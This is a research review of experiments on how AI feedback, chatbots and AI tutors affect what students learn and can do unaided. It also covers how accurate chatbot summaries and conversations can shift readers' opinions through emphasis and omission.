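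In *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave 197 adult students feedback on 13 practice questions about combining words and pictures in teaching materials, then tested them after the feedback had stopped. Some students received comments that experienced educators had written in advance. Others received comments that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, generated for their answers, along with the most relevant lecture slide and an optional spoken explanation. Both groups improved, and their final scores didn't differ significantly. The AI group found the feedback clearer and reported less mental effort than the other group did.

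Students took the final test unaided, but it was undemanding because it repeated the questions from the first test within the same session of about an hour. Students may have remembered the questions, and no group practised without feedback, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the comments. "Equivalent" in the title is also too strong, because Zhao and colleagues didn't decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. The lower mental effort may mean that students wasted less effort on finding the relevant slide, or that they did less of the thinking.

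Writing is a harder test, because students can apply what they have learned to an entirely new text. Scherer, Graham and Busse (2026), in *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?*, combined 33 studies of automated feedback, from grammar checkers to ChatGPT, at secondary schools and universities. Overall, the feedback improved writing by 0.36 SD. Grammar and spelling were 0.31 SD better immediately after feedback, but this advantage had fallen to 0.02 SD by the follow-up tests. Structure, content and coherence also improved by 0.31 SD at first, and their advantage at follow-up was 0.54 SD.

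One possible explanation for this pattern is that students mostly accept corrections to spelling but have to rebuild a badly organised argument themselves. The effect of feedback would then last where students still have work to do after reading it. The rise from 0.31 to 0.54 may not mean that students kept improving, since the studies with a follow-up may differ from those without one. Scherer and colleagues also report that little of the learning transferred to new writing tasks, and that the effects of feedback from ChatGPT were not significant. Their search ended with 2024, so it missed the much stronger models that students use now. Stronger models give better advice but also write better replacement sentences, and it's unclear which matters more for what students can do alone.

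All this assumes that students use the feedback, and many don't, as Meyer, Köller and colleagues note in *The Future of Feedback* (2026), a report on a meeting of 50 researchers. The researchers also worried that students who do use AI feedback may rely on it to monitor their work instead of doing so themselves.

In *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?* (2025), Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues tested which kind of AI feedback students act on. They ran a semester-long randomized trial with 329 students in a university course on design and programming. The students wrote study materials for one another, such as multiple-choice questions, and an AI commented on each before they submitted it. The AI gave one group directive feedback, telling them what to change and often supplying the new wording. For a quiz question about web design, for example, it offered a clearer version and a more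 plausible wrong answer. It gave a second group metacognitive feedback, asking, for instance, whether a reader could understand the question without seeing the options, and left the rewording to the student. The third group got a mixture of the two.

Students revised their work 21.1% of the time after directive feedback, 12.1% after metacognitive feedback and 27.5% after feedback that combined the two. The metacognitive group revised significantly less than the other two groups, whose rates did not differ reliably. The quality of the submitted materials, which peers and instructors helped to rate, was about the same in all three groups.

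Alsaiari and colleagues suggest that many students in the metacognitive group thought about the questions and then decided not to revise their work. They point out that this group took about as long as the others to submit after receiving feedback. But students may have spent some of that time on other things, so these data can't distinguish "thoughtful inaction" from ignoring the feedback. Like a prompt to self-explain, a question helps only students who try to answer it. The equal quality scores don't show whether students considered the questions either, because there were so few revisions that the feedback had little chance to affect the scores, and the typical submission already scored 4.3 out of 5.

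The trial measured work that students submitted with the AI's help, so it can't show which feedback taught them most. Each student had to submit three pieces of study material, one every four weeks, and the AI commented on all of them. If the researchers had switched the AI off for the last piece, they could have seen whether students who had spent two months answering its questions were better at questioning their own drafts than those who had followed its instructions.

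## What people can do alone after learning with AI

Alsaiari and colleagues left the AI on for every piece of work their students handed in. Other researchers have switched it off before testing people. In some of these experiments, people who had learned with AI did better than people who hadn't, while in others they did worse or about the same.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Bastani and colleagues, reports the best-known example of students doing worse on their own after practising with AI. In the trial, 839 Turkish high-school students practised mathematics in three groups. One group could ask OpenAI's GPT-4 anything, another used a guarded version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers, and the third had no AI. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with the plain chatbot solved 48%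 more practice problems than students without AI, and those with the guarded version solved 127% more. All the students then took an exam without AI, and those who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes convert that loss to 0.19 SD and put the guarded group at −0.01 SD. The guarded group got more than twice as many practice problems right, but this made no visible difference to their exam performance.

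In Contractor and Reyes's own experiment, by contrast, students who could use AI while learning did better afterwards without it. The researchers gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR (a gene-editing method) and write an essay of about 500 words. All the students got an introductory text and could search the web. A randomly chosen group could also use AI, with ChatGPT already open on their screens. On a test straight afterwards, with everything closed, students in the group without AI got 56.3% of the questions right, and the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD). On a surprise test a week later, the AI group scored 3.9 points higher (0.21 SD). The students also wrote a new essay without AI, and graders rated the AI group's essays 0.24 SD higher.

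Both test results need some caution. The 95% confidence interval for the later gain runs from about −0.01 to 0.44 SD, so it only just includes zero. In the immediate test, students in the AI group more often broke the rules by looking things up, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules in the test a week later, so the later gain is probably more trustworthy, despite its wide interval.

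Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments in which students learned with or without AI and then took a test without it. On average, the students who had learned with AI scored 0.19 SD higher, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. The results varied widely between experiments. Medical students in China who reviewed orthopaedics with ChatGPT for a week scored 0.40 SD higher than classmates who used ordinary internet sources. Young beginners in programming did 1.67 SD better while they had an AI code generator, but 0.05 SD worse on a test without it right afterward.

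Contractor and Reyes included only studies of students. Their average might well have been lower if they had also included studies of working professionals and adults recruited online, since some of the clearest losses come from those groups. They also combined plain chatbots with tools that researchers had set up for teaching. The average is good evidence that learning with AI doesn't generally leave students worse off, but it is little help in predicting what to expect from a particular chatbot on a particular task.

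The Turkish and American students were also learning different things. The Turkish students were practising methods, and a chatbot that solves the problem takes away that practice. The American students needed to understand a new topic, and reading a good explanation may be enough for that. Koedinger's distinction between ideas and routines would predict this difference. Still, the pooled studies fit the prediction only loosely. For example, dental students who trained for an operation with videos and ChatGPT later scored 0.67 SD higher on a practical test than those who had only the videos.

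### Tutoring and delegation

Contractor and Reyes have another explanation, which they set out as a small economic model. A student has to learn about a topic and hand in an essay. She can put effort into research (r), which means reading and searching, and into writing (w). Both add to her knowledge (K), and the quality of her essay (Q) depends on her writing and on what she knows. In slightly simplified notation:

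K = a·r + b·w

Q = w + c·K

Here a and b are the knowledge she gains from one unit of each kind of effort, and c is how much of her knowledge shows in the essay. She values a unit of knowledge at k and a unit of essay quality at q. Effort costs her (r² + w²)/2, so each additional unit is harder than the one before. Her best choice is then

r = a·(k + c·q)

w = b·(k + c·q) + q

The part in brackets means that she benefits from knowledge both for its own sake and because it improves the essay. She also benefits directly from writing, which is where the extra q comes from.

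An AI tutor raises a to a + t, because she gets more out of a difficult passage when she can ask what it means. This makes reading more worthwhile, so she does more of it. But she can also have the AI write the essay. In that case nothing she does affects the essay's quality, so every term with q disappears and her best choice becomes r = (a + t)·k and w = b·k. She still reads and takes notes to the extent that she cares about the topic, but no longer for the sake of the essay.

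The table shows the results when every constant equals 1, as in Contractor and Reyes's illustration, and the tutor makes her reading 50% more productive (t = 0.5).

| What the AI does | Research effort | Writing effort | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Explains | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Writes the essay | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Explains and writes the essay | 1.5 | 1 | 3.25 |

In this example, a student who gets explanations and also delegates the essay learns less than she would have without AI. The explanations would have to double what she gets from reading to bring her back to 5.

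She may also delegate to an AI that writes worse than she does. With these numbers and no tutor, her own essay would have a quality of 8, but she would settle for an AI essay with a quality of 5.5 because it saves her effort. Good explanations make delegating less tempting, because what she learns improves the essay she writes herself. Better AI could therefore make her either more or less likely to delegate. The Middlebury students used GPT-4o in spring 2025, and today's models are better at explaining and at writing essays.

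This account fits the loss in Turkey, where the plain chatbot would do the practice problems for anyone who asked. It fits the guarded group less well. Those students couldn't delegate the problems, so the hints should have left them better off than students without AI, but they did no better on the exam. This is probably because t can't be negative in the model, so an explanation can never do harm. Research on tutoring gives good grounds to doubt that assumption, because a hint can spare a student the search that would have taught her something.

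### Students who asked and students who delegated

The Middlebury chat logs allow a rough check. A research assistant read the conversations and sorted the students who had used ChatGPT by whether they had it explain things or comment on their work, do the work for them, or both. The table shows each group's difference from the students without AI, in standard deviations.

| ChatGPT's role | Students | Test, same day | Essay, same day, with AI | Test, a week later | Essay, a week later, without AI |
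|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained or commented | 46 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Did both | 20 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Did the work | 7 | 0.29 | 1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

The essay results matched the prediction. The students who delegated to the AI handed in by far the best first essays, but when they wrote alone a week later, their advantage was gone. The students who asked for explanations gained almost nothing on the first essay but seem to have kept what they learned.

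However, only seven students delegated everything, and their result on the later test is compatible with anything from a loss of 1 SD to a gain of half an SD. The comparison also isn't randomized, because the students chose how to use ChatGPT. Five of the seven were men, and the group had scored higher on the opening test than the students who asked for explanations. According to Contractor and Reyes, people who delegate tend to care less about the topic or more about their free time. Such students might have forgotten more by the following week no matter how they had studied.

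The 20 students who asked for explanations and also delegated the essay did at least as well on both tests as those who only asked for explanations. This fits poorly with the model, in which delegating the essay cancels much of the benefit of explanations. Perhaps someone who gets a draft, questions it and rewrites parts of it is still working on the essay. The model can't represent this, since students in it write either the whole essay or none of it.

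Only trials that assign people to different ways of using the same tool can settle whether the way they use it matters. Contractor and Reyes list six such trials. In four of them, learners whom the researchers had steered away from simply taking answers did better later.

### After a quarter of an hour with the answers

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, with each problem and its solution already loaded, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Most adults have already learned fractions, so the AI mainly took away a chance to practise. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these,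 compared with 73% for those who had worked alone. They also skipped 20%, compared with 11%, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

The researchers point out a flaw in this first result. They excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but anyone with the AI could pass that check by asking it for answers. The exclusions removed 41 of the 163 people who worked alone and 6 of the 191 with AI, so more of the weak solvers stayed in the AI group.

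In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues checked everyone's ability beforehand, and the gap between the groups shrank. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the others solved 77%, a difference of 0.19 SD. The AI group skipped 10% and the others 7%, a difference that was no longer significant. They report the same general pattern in a third experiment, on reading comprehension. For fractions at least, the evidence that AI lowered performance is stronger than the evidence that it made people give up.

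Afterwards, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers. These people solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications and 89% for those who hadn't used the AI at all. The three groups had done about equally well on the opening problems, which makes the comparison a little more convincing, but here too people chose how to use the AI. Those who asked for hints also did no better than people working alone, who solved 77%.

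The fraction experiments encouraged delegation, because Liu and colleagues paid people the same whatever they answered and told them to use the AI however they liked. Contractor and Reyes gave students lottery tickets for correct test answers. In their model, k and q were both small in the fraction experiments, so people had little reason not to save effort. The result may still apply to the many people who use chatbots for tasks they don't care about, but the same AI could have a different effect on someone preparing for an exam.

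Professional programmers have more reason to learn, but they can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin studied developers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI scored substantially worse on a later test without it, according to Contractor and Reyes. Among the AI users, those who had the assistant explain the code it generated did better than those who delegated the task or repeatedly asked it to fix errors. The study was small, and the comparison among AI users wasn't randomized either.

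*The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that AI should reveal as little of the answer as possible. In the experiment, 132 people solved puzzles by using a list of logical clues to put six objects in the right order. For 20 minutes in the middle of the session, some of them could request help once per puzzle, for a small points penalty. The help revealed the position of one object in one group and the positions of three in another. It was always correct and never included a reason.

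When three positions were revealed, people did better than the control group while they had the help, though the evidence for this is weak, and about as well once it was gone. When one position was revealed, they did no better at the time and somewhat worse afterwards, though the later difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.08). Wu and colleagues suspect that revealing one position interrupted people's thinking without making the puzzle much easier. Sometimes the hint only repeated one of the clues.

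People who requested help on more than 40% of the puzzles later placed 4.15 objects correctly on average. People with similar starting scores who had never used the AI placed 4.99 and were also faster. Those who requested help on fewer puzzles matched their counterparts or did slightly better. Wu and colleagues randomly assigned how much information people could get but not how often they asked for it, so heavy users may just have been people who were finding the puzzles hard to learn. In the group that could see three positions, people with low starting scores asked for help sooner and more often. The gap between them and the stronger solvers was wider at the end than in the group without AI.

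All of this help gave only parts of the answer, so none of it was an explanation in the sense used here. Someone who learns that object F belongs in fourth place is left to work out why, and can move on without doing so.

### Finishing sooner

In the Middlebury experiment, students with and without AI spent almost the same time studying, about 33 minutes. They had to stay in the room for most of an hour, so finishing early gained them little. Those with AI spent a little less of their time writing and a little more reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes therefore measured how much students learn from a given amount of time. They warn that students at home may use AI to save time instead, in which case the total effect depends on what they do with the time they save.

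Research on Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues (2026) suggests that this matters a great deal. Contractor and Reyes report that the students who used AI lost marks in exams, mostly those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on their homework as students without AI got the same exam scores as them. Students who rush their homework may be less interested in it to begin with.

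In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million learning interactions from 2015 to 2025 on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They had no record of who used AI, so they compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot for an answer to copy back, with graph problems that require the student to read a plot and move things around on the screen. After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

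In supervised college placement tests, the gap in time between word problems and graph problems didn't change, which suggests that students hadn't simply become quicker at word problems. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to graph problems, rose by 85% in unsupervised tests but fell by 25% in supervised ones. For a word problem that 70% of students used to get right, that fall would mean that about 64% do now.

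The supervised result is based on 6,698 answers, and the interval for the fall runs from 2% to 44%, so the size of the loss is very uncertain. Rismanchian and colleagues also took the study times and the test answers from different datasets, so they can't show that the students who rushed were the ones who forgot. AI use is still the most plausible explanation, because it is hard to think of a change in teaching or in the student population that would raise unsupervised scores on word problems and lower supervised ones. The data don't show whether students read any explanations, but a student who pastes in a problem and copies out a number probably hasn't spent long on one.

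### Having a tutor and using it

Contractor and Reyes's gain of 0.28 SD is the effect of being allowed to use AI. About a third of the students who had permission never typed anything into the ChatGPT account. If permission made no difference to them, the whole gain came from the others, and the effect on students who used AI because they were allowed to is 0.41 SD. This estimate covers everything those students did with ChatGPT, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reading explanations. Of the students with access, 56% asked ChatGPT to explain something at least once, and 29% had it draft text.

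The difference between having access to AI and using it is larger in trials that last for months, which were rare until recently. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 800 papers relevant to AI in schools, collected up to October 2025. It found 20 with strong causal evidence, none of which studied students in American schools.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students who needed help with mathematics already had daily sessions of extra help. In these sessions, randomly chosen students used Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The researchers had set Khanmigo to coach rather than give answers. Over a school year, the students gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations (SD), enough to move a median student to about the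 53rd percentile. The researchers estimate a gain of 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation. Khan Academy has produced similar gains without AI.

Almost all the students (96%) tried Khanmigo at least once, but few used it much. The median student wrote to it on a third of the days she practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. The trial therefore measured the effect of giving students access to Khanmigo. They read too few of its explanations for the trial to establish whether the explanations work.

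Low use is an old problem in educational software. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use such programs as much as their makers recommend. She also reports on Goblins, an AI tutor that 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona could talk to aloud. Half of them used it for at least two problems a week, and these students scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in mathematics at the end of the year than similar students who used it less. But nobody assigned them to use it more, so they may have been keener on mathematics already.

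In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues gave a practice program to more than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County, and an AI tutor to only some of them, to measure what the AI added. Students with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but were more accurate on those they reached. A week later, the most encouraging result came from students who had AI and had to master each step before moving on, though their gains were only marginally significant and mostly limited to material they had practised. These modest gains suggest that explanations can add something when the program makes students deal with their mistakes.

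Even a tutor that students use can still displace other ways of learning. The University of Maryland built an AI assistant that answers questions from instructor-selected course materials. Barshay reports that the provost asked for a trial before offering it to all 40,000 students. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their courses in autumn 2025, with 2,379 students in all. Where they could compare sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the assistant, enough to move a median student to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, a difference that was not significant at the 5% level.

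In the sections with the assistant, recorded participation on the course website (discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments) also fell by 0.90 SD. Within those sections, students who used the assistant were more likely than those who didn't to say they asked their instructor fewer questions. About 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. Liu, Sweet and colleagues think the assistant may have replaced activities that help students learn. Students might learn less if they skip quizzes, but not if they use the assistant to look up deadlines.

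Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement*, welcomes the trial as the kind of careful study the field needs, but ends his headline with the question "Or does it?" With 15 instructors on each side, a few strict graders in one group could produce a sizeable difference. The instructors knew whether their students had the assistant and in most courses presumably set the grades themselves, so their expectations may have affected the marks. Final grades also reflect more than what students can do unaided. If quizzes and discussion posts count towards the grade, a student who skips them gets a lower one even if she has learned just as much. The fall in participation is probably too large to be due to chance, but a common exam would be a much better test of whether students had learned less.

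*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM Team at Google and the education company Eedi, describes the trial that came closest to testing the explanations themselves. The 2025 trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. Every student who got a question wrong received help at once. Some saw a written hint about their mistake. Others chatted with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, and a human tutor checked each of LearnLM's messages before it was sent. More than 90% of students corrected their answer after a chat with either tutor, compared with 65% after a hint.

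The more demanding measure was the first question on the next topic, which students answered without help. They got it right 66.2% of the time after LearnLM, 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint. The advantage over hints is convincing. The 5.5-point advantage over human tutors is less certain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The next topic built directly on the last one, so the result shows transfer to closely related material at best. The trial had no later exam.

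Human tutors supervised LearnLM, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from the AI. They sent 76.4% of its messages with trivial changes or none, and found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. They most often stepped in to change the pace. LearnLM tended to draft more questions after a student had found the answer and wanted to leave, and the tutors let the student go.

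## How an accurate explanation can carry a point of view

The tutors who checked LearnLM's messages found almost no factual errors. In algebra, a low error rate is most of what a checker needs to know. But an answer about the Seattle strike could have every date and number right and still leave its reader more favourable to strikes than another accurate answer would have.

Researchers have two good accounts of how an accurate explanation can carry a point of view. Political scientists describe how emphasis changes the weight a reader gives to things she already cares about. Psychologists who study teaching describe what a learner concludes from what a teacher leaves out. Both groups express their accounts in simple mathematics.

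### Emphasis

In "Framing Theory" (2007), the political scientists Chong and Druckman treat an attitude as a sum. Someone who judges a strike has several considerations in mind. Each has a value (v), meaning how good or bad it makes the strike look to her, and a weight (w), meaning how much it counts in her judgement:

attitude = v₁·w₁ + v₂·w₂ + …

Suppose a reader has only two considerations. She counts workers' rights in the strike's favour, at +2, and public disruption against it, at −2. With equal weights of 0.5 they cancel out, and her attitude is 0. A chatbot then gives her an accurate answer with two paragraphs on wages and the employers' attempt to divide the workers, and one sentence on the halted city. If this moves her weights to 0.6 for rights and 0.4 for disruption, the sum becomes

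(2 × 0.6) + (−2 × 0.4) = 1.2 − 0.8 = +0.4

She now mildly favours the strike, although she values workers' rights and dislikes disruption exactly as much as before.

She could also have reached +0.4 by learning a relevant fact. If the chatbot had told her that the strikers kept the hospitals supplied, she might have judged the disruption less bad than before, say −1.2. At equal weights, that gives 1 − 0.6 = +0.4. An opinion scale would record the same change in both cases.

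The formula also suggests that emphasis should matter most to people who see something on both sides. If the weights add up to 1, moving 0.1 of weight from disruption to rights changes the attitude by 0.1 times the gap between the two values. For this reader the gap is 4, which gives the change of 0.4. A union organiser might see the disruption as a sign of strength and value it at +1. His gap is only 1, so the same answer moves him by 0.1.

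This account is weak in one respect: nobody can observe a value or a weight directly, so a researcher who measures only the total can explain any change by choosing suitable weights afterwards. No set of weights is neutral, either. Even if an explanation gives rights and disruption one paragraph each, a historian could object that this makes one of them look more important than it was.

### Omission

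A reader might have good reason to trust an answer's emphasis. If someone who knows the subject spends two paragraphs on wages, wages probably mattered. The same reasoning applies to what an answer leaves out. If a friend who knows labour history describes the Seattle strike and never mentions fighting, you would correctly conclude that there was little or none.

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, and Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, work out this kind of inference with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities when new evidence comes in. Take a toy that has either one function or two, with both possibilities equally likely. Someone shows a child one function, a squeak. If the toy has only one function, that is all anyone could show. If it has two, a teacher who knew about both would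 probably show both, and would stop at one only 10% of the time, say. The chance that the squeak is the only function is then

(0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.91

Now suppose the person had never seen the toy before and set off the squeak by accident. If the toy had a second function, she would have missed it perhaps 80% of the time. Replacing 0.1 with 0.8 gives a probability of 0.56 that there is no second function, hardly more than the 0.5 the child started with. The child has seen the same squeak in both cases, but with the teacher, the child has also learned that there is probably nothing else to find.

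The 10% doesn't have to be a guess. In the model of Shafto and colleagues, the teacher and the learner each reason about the other:

learner's belief in h after seeing d ∝ (chance that the teacher shows d if h is true) × (prior belief in h)

chance that the teacher shows d if h is true ∝ (learner's belief in h after seeing d)^α

Here h is a hypothesis, such as "the toy has two functions", d is what the teacher shows, and ∝ means "in proportion to". The exponent α sets how strictly the teacher picks the most helpful example. When α is 0, she picks an accurate example at random, and when it is very high, she always picks the best one. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1.

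Suppose the learner first assumes that a teacher whose toy has two functions is equally likely to show one or both. If she sees one, she puts the probability that the toy has only one function at 0.67 and the probability that it has two at 0.33. A teacher who foresees this knows that showing both would make the learner certain there are two, while showing one would leave her belief in two at 0.33. The teacher therefore shows one with probability 0.33 ÷ (0.33 + 1), or 25%. A learner who foresees that is more confident, on seeing one function, that there is only one, and the reasoning continues in the same way.

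| Rounds of reasoning | Chance that a teacher who knows of two functions shows only one | Learner's belief that there is only one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 17% | 0.86 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.89 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.91 |

If the rounds continue, the learner's belief approaches certainty. Shafto and colleagues point out that the model can describe the outcome even if people don't go through these steps in their heads.

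They tested the idea on 73 students with a guessing game. Some students saw a rectangle and chose points inside or outside it to help someone else work out where it was. They strongly favoured the corners for points inside and stayed close to the edge for points outside. Students then had to guess a hidden rectangle from two points. Those who believed that a teacher had chosen the points tended to draw a rectangle with the points in its corners, as if the points marked its limits. Students who had picked the points themselves showed no reliable tendency to do so.

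Bonawitz and colleagues tested 85 preschool children with a toy made of coloured pipes. It could squeak, light up, play notes and show a reversed reflection. An experimenter demonstrated the squeak to one group as a lesson ("This is how my toy works!"). She gave a second group the same lesson but broke off right afterwards, saying she had forgotten to write something down. A third group saw her set off the squeak as if by accident, and a fourth saw no demonstration. She then invited every child to play and figure out how the toy worked.

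| What the child saw | Seconds of play | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete lesson | 119 | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 180 | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| Apparent accident | 133 | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.2 | 1.15 |

The most informative comparison is with the children whose lesson was interrupted. They heard the same words and saw the same squeak, but they had reason to think the teacher hadn't finished, and they explored about as widely as children who had no lesson.

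In a second experiment with 64 children, some only overheard the lesson. Those who overheard the experimenter teaching another child found an average of 0.75 other functions, not much more than the 0.50 found by children she taught directly. Those who overheard her teaching their parent found 1.31. This fits the model, since a teacher chooses what to show based on what her pupil already knows, and an adult might not need to hear about the other functions. The children may also have paid less attention to their own parent than to an unfamiliar child, although they learned the squeak equally well in both cases.

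Neither group of researchers tested machines, so it is an assumption that people draw the same conclusions from what a chatbot leaves out. The assumption seems reasonable for readers who regard the chatbot as knowledgeable and helpful, but those readers would often be wrong. A chatbot limited to three paragraphs is more like the experimenter who had to stop early. Suppose that if the strike had a second important cause, the chatbot would leave it out half the time. A reader who knew this should put the chance that there was no second cause at 0.67, but a reader who treats the chatbot like the teacher in the toy example will put it at 0.91.

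An accurate answer can leave a reader with a specific false belief. For example, an answer that focuses on the officials' alarm might leave out that the Seattle strikers served food and supplied hospitals. A reader who assumes the answer is complete may conclude that the city went hungry, even though every statement in it is accurate.

A researcher could ask readers what the other side would say about the strike, to tell whether they have drawn a conclusion from an omission or changed how much weight they give to each consideration. Readers who have changed the weights still know about the food and the hospitals but care less about them, while those who have drawn a conclusion from the omission don't know about them and may be confident that there is nothing to know.

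### Four accounts of the same strike

In experiments on the Seattle strike, the same text affected readers' factual knowledge and their opinions differently. Karell and colleagues first gave 193 people about 500 words on the strike, either from ChatGPT or from a blog post by experts at the University of Washington. Those who read ChatGPT's version scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on a test of facts straight afterwards. The comparison somewhat favoured ChatGPT, because the researchers had given it the test questions and answers and told it to cover them.

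Their second experiment, with 1,912 people, removed that advantage by using only questions that readers could answer from any of the texts. Everyone read about two events, the Seattle strike and the Third World Liberation Front's campaign. The Front was a coalition of student groups that began pressing American universities in 1968 to teach the histories of ethnic minorities. One group read Wikipedia's accounts, which the researchers had edited to match the length of the other texts. A second group read GPT-4o's default summaries. The other two groups read summaries that GPT-4o wrote after the researchers gave it answers to an opinion survey, typically liberal answers for one group and typically conservative answers for the other.

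Readers of the default summaries again scored 0.48 SD higher on factual recall than readers of Wikipedia. Readers of the liberal and conservative summaries also outscored Wikipedia readers, and those who read the conservative summaries scored slightly higher than readers of the other two AI versions. Karell and colleagues suspect that the AI texts were easier to read, since their sentences tended to be shorter. Telling people that an AI had written the text made no significant difference. A teacher who judged these texts by a factual quiz would have approved all three AI versions.

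*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports the readers' opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether a curriculum should promote social justice. The events, the four groups and the number of participants match, so the two papers evidently describe the same experiment. The opinion scale runs from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

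| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | n/a |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The difference for the default summaries matters most here because nobody had asked GPT-4o to lean in any direction. It is small, at 0.14 SD, which is enough to move a median reader to about the 56th percentile.

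The effect of the default summaries is also fragile, because it was not significant when Shu and colleagues analyzed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately. Smaller groups give less precise estimates, so a real effect of this size could easily go undetected. But a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each group, which is hard to reconcile with an effect in the whole sample. The liberal summaries are better evidence that accurate text can move opinions, because they moved all three groups about 0.2 points in the liberal direction. The conservative summaries reliably moved only conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have worked against GPT-4o's own leanings.

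The researchers compared opinions only after people had read the texts, so these are differences between groups of readers. The default summaries may have made people more liberal, or Wikipedia may have made them more conservative. Karell and colleagues say they don't regard Wikipedia as unbiased and chose it because people use it.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of emphasis from that of omission. The texts shared the facts tested in the quiz but differed in what else they included, so some readers may have learned a relevant fact that others didn't. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask readers what they believed about each strike afterward and which considerations they had used.

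Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also tended to write liberal-leaning summaries of other events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, but they tested the effect on readers with only these two events. They used one model, now superseded, and other models may lean less or in another direction.

### Conversations about budgets and values

A reader can't reply to a summary. In a conversation, the chatbot can return to a consideration several times, and the person also spends time talking about it.

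In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 Americans discuss the defence budget with one of three chatbots. Participants rated their preferred spending from 1 (substantially decrease) to 8 (substantially increase) before and after exchanging at least six messages with the chatbot. The researchers intended all three to give the same accurate facts, but one presented cuts as a way to reduce waste and deficits, another presented higher spending as essential for a stable economy, and the third stayed neutral.

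People who talked to the chatbot that favoured more spending raised their rating by 0.18 points on average. Those who talked to the one that favoured cuts lowered theirs by 0.44, but those who talked to the neutral chatbot also lowered theirs, by 0.25. Only the pro-spending chatbot's effect differed significantly from the neutral chatbot's, by 0.43 points. Without the neutral chatbot, the researchers could have mistaken most of the drop after the pro-cuts conversation for the effect of its framing.

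Wise and colleagues conclude that framing alone can change such decisions. This is hard to accept because they told the two partisan chatbots to "persuasively convince the user", so the experiment was close to openly persuasive dialogue. The chatbots could have succeeded through persistence or sympathy as much as through the values they appealed to.

The paper also reports a backfire effect, in which people whose values clash with the chatbot's framing move further away from it. Its figures give little support for this. Among conservatives, 12 of 35 supported higher spending after talking to the chatbot that favoured cuts, compared with 9 of 35 after talking to the neutral one. Among liberals, 11% supported lower spending after talking to the chatbot that favoured higher spending, compared with 13% after talking to the neutral one. Most of the liberals the paper counts as resisting didn't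 change their answer.

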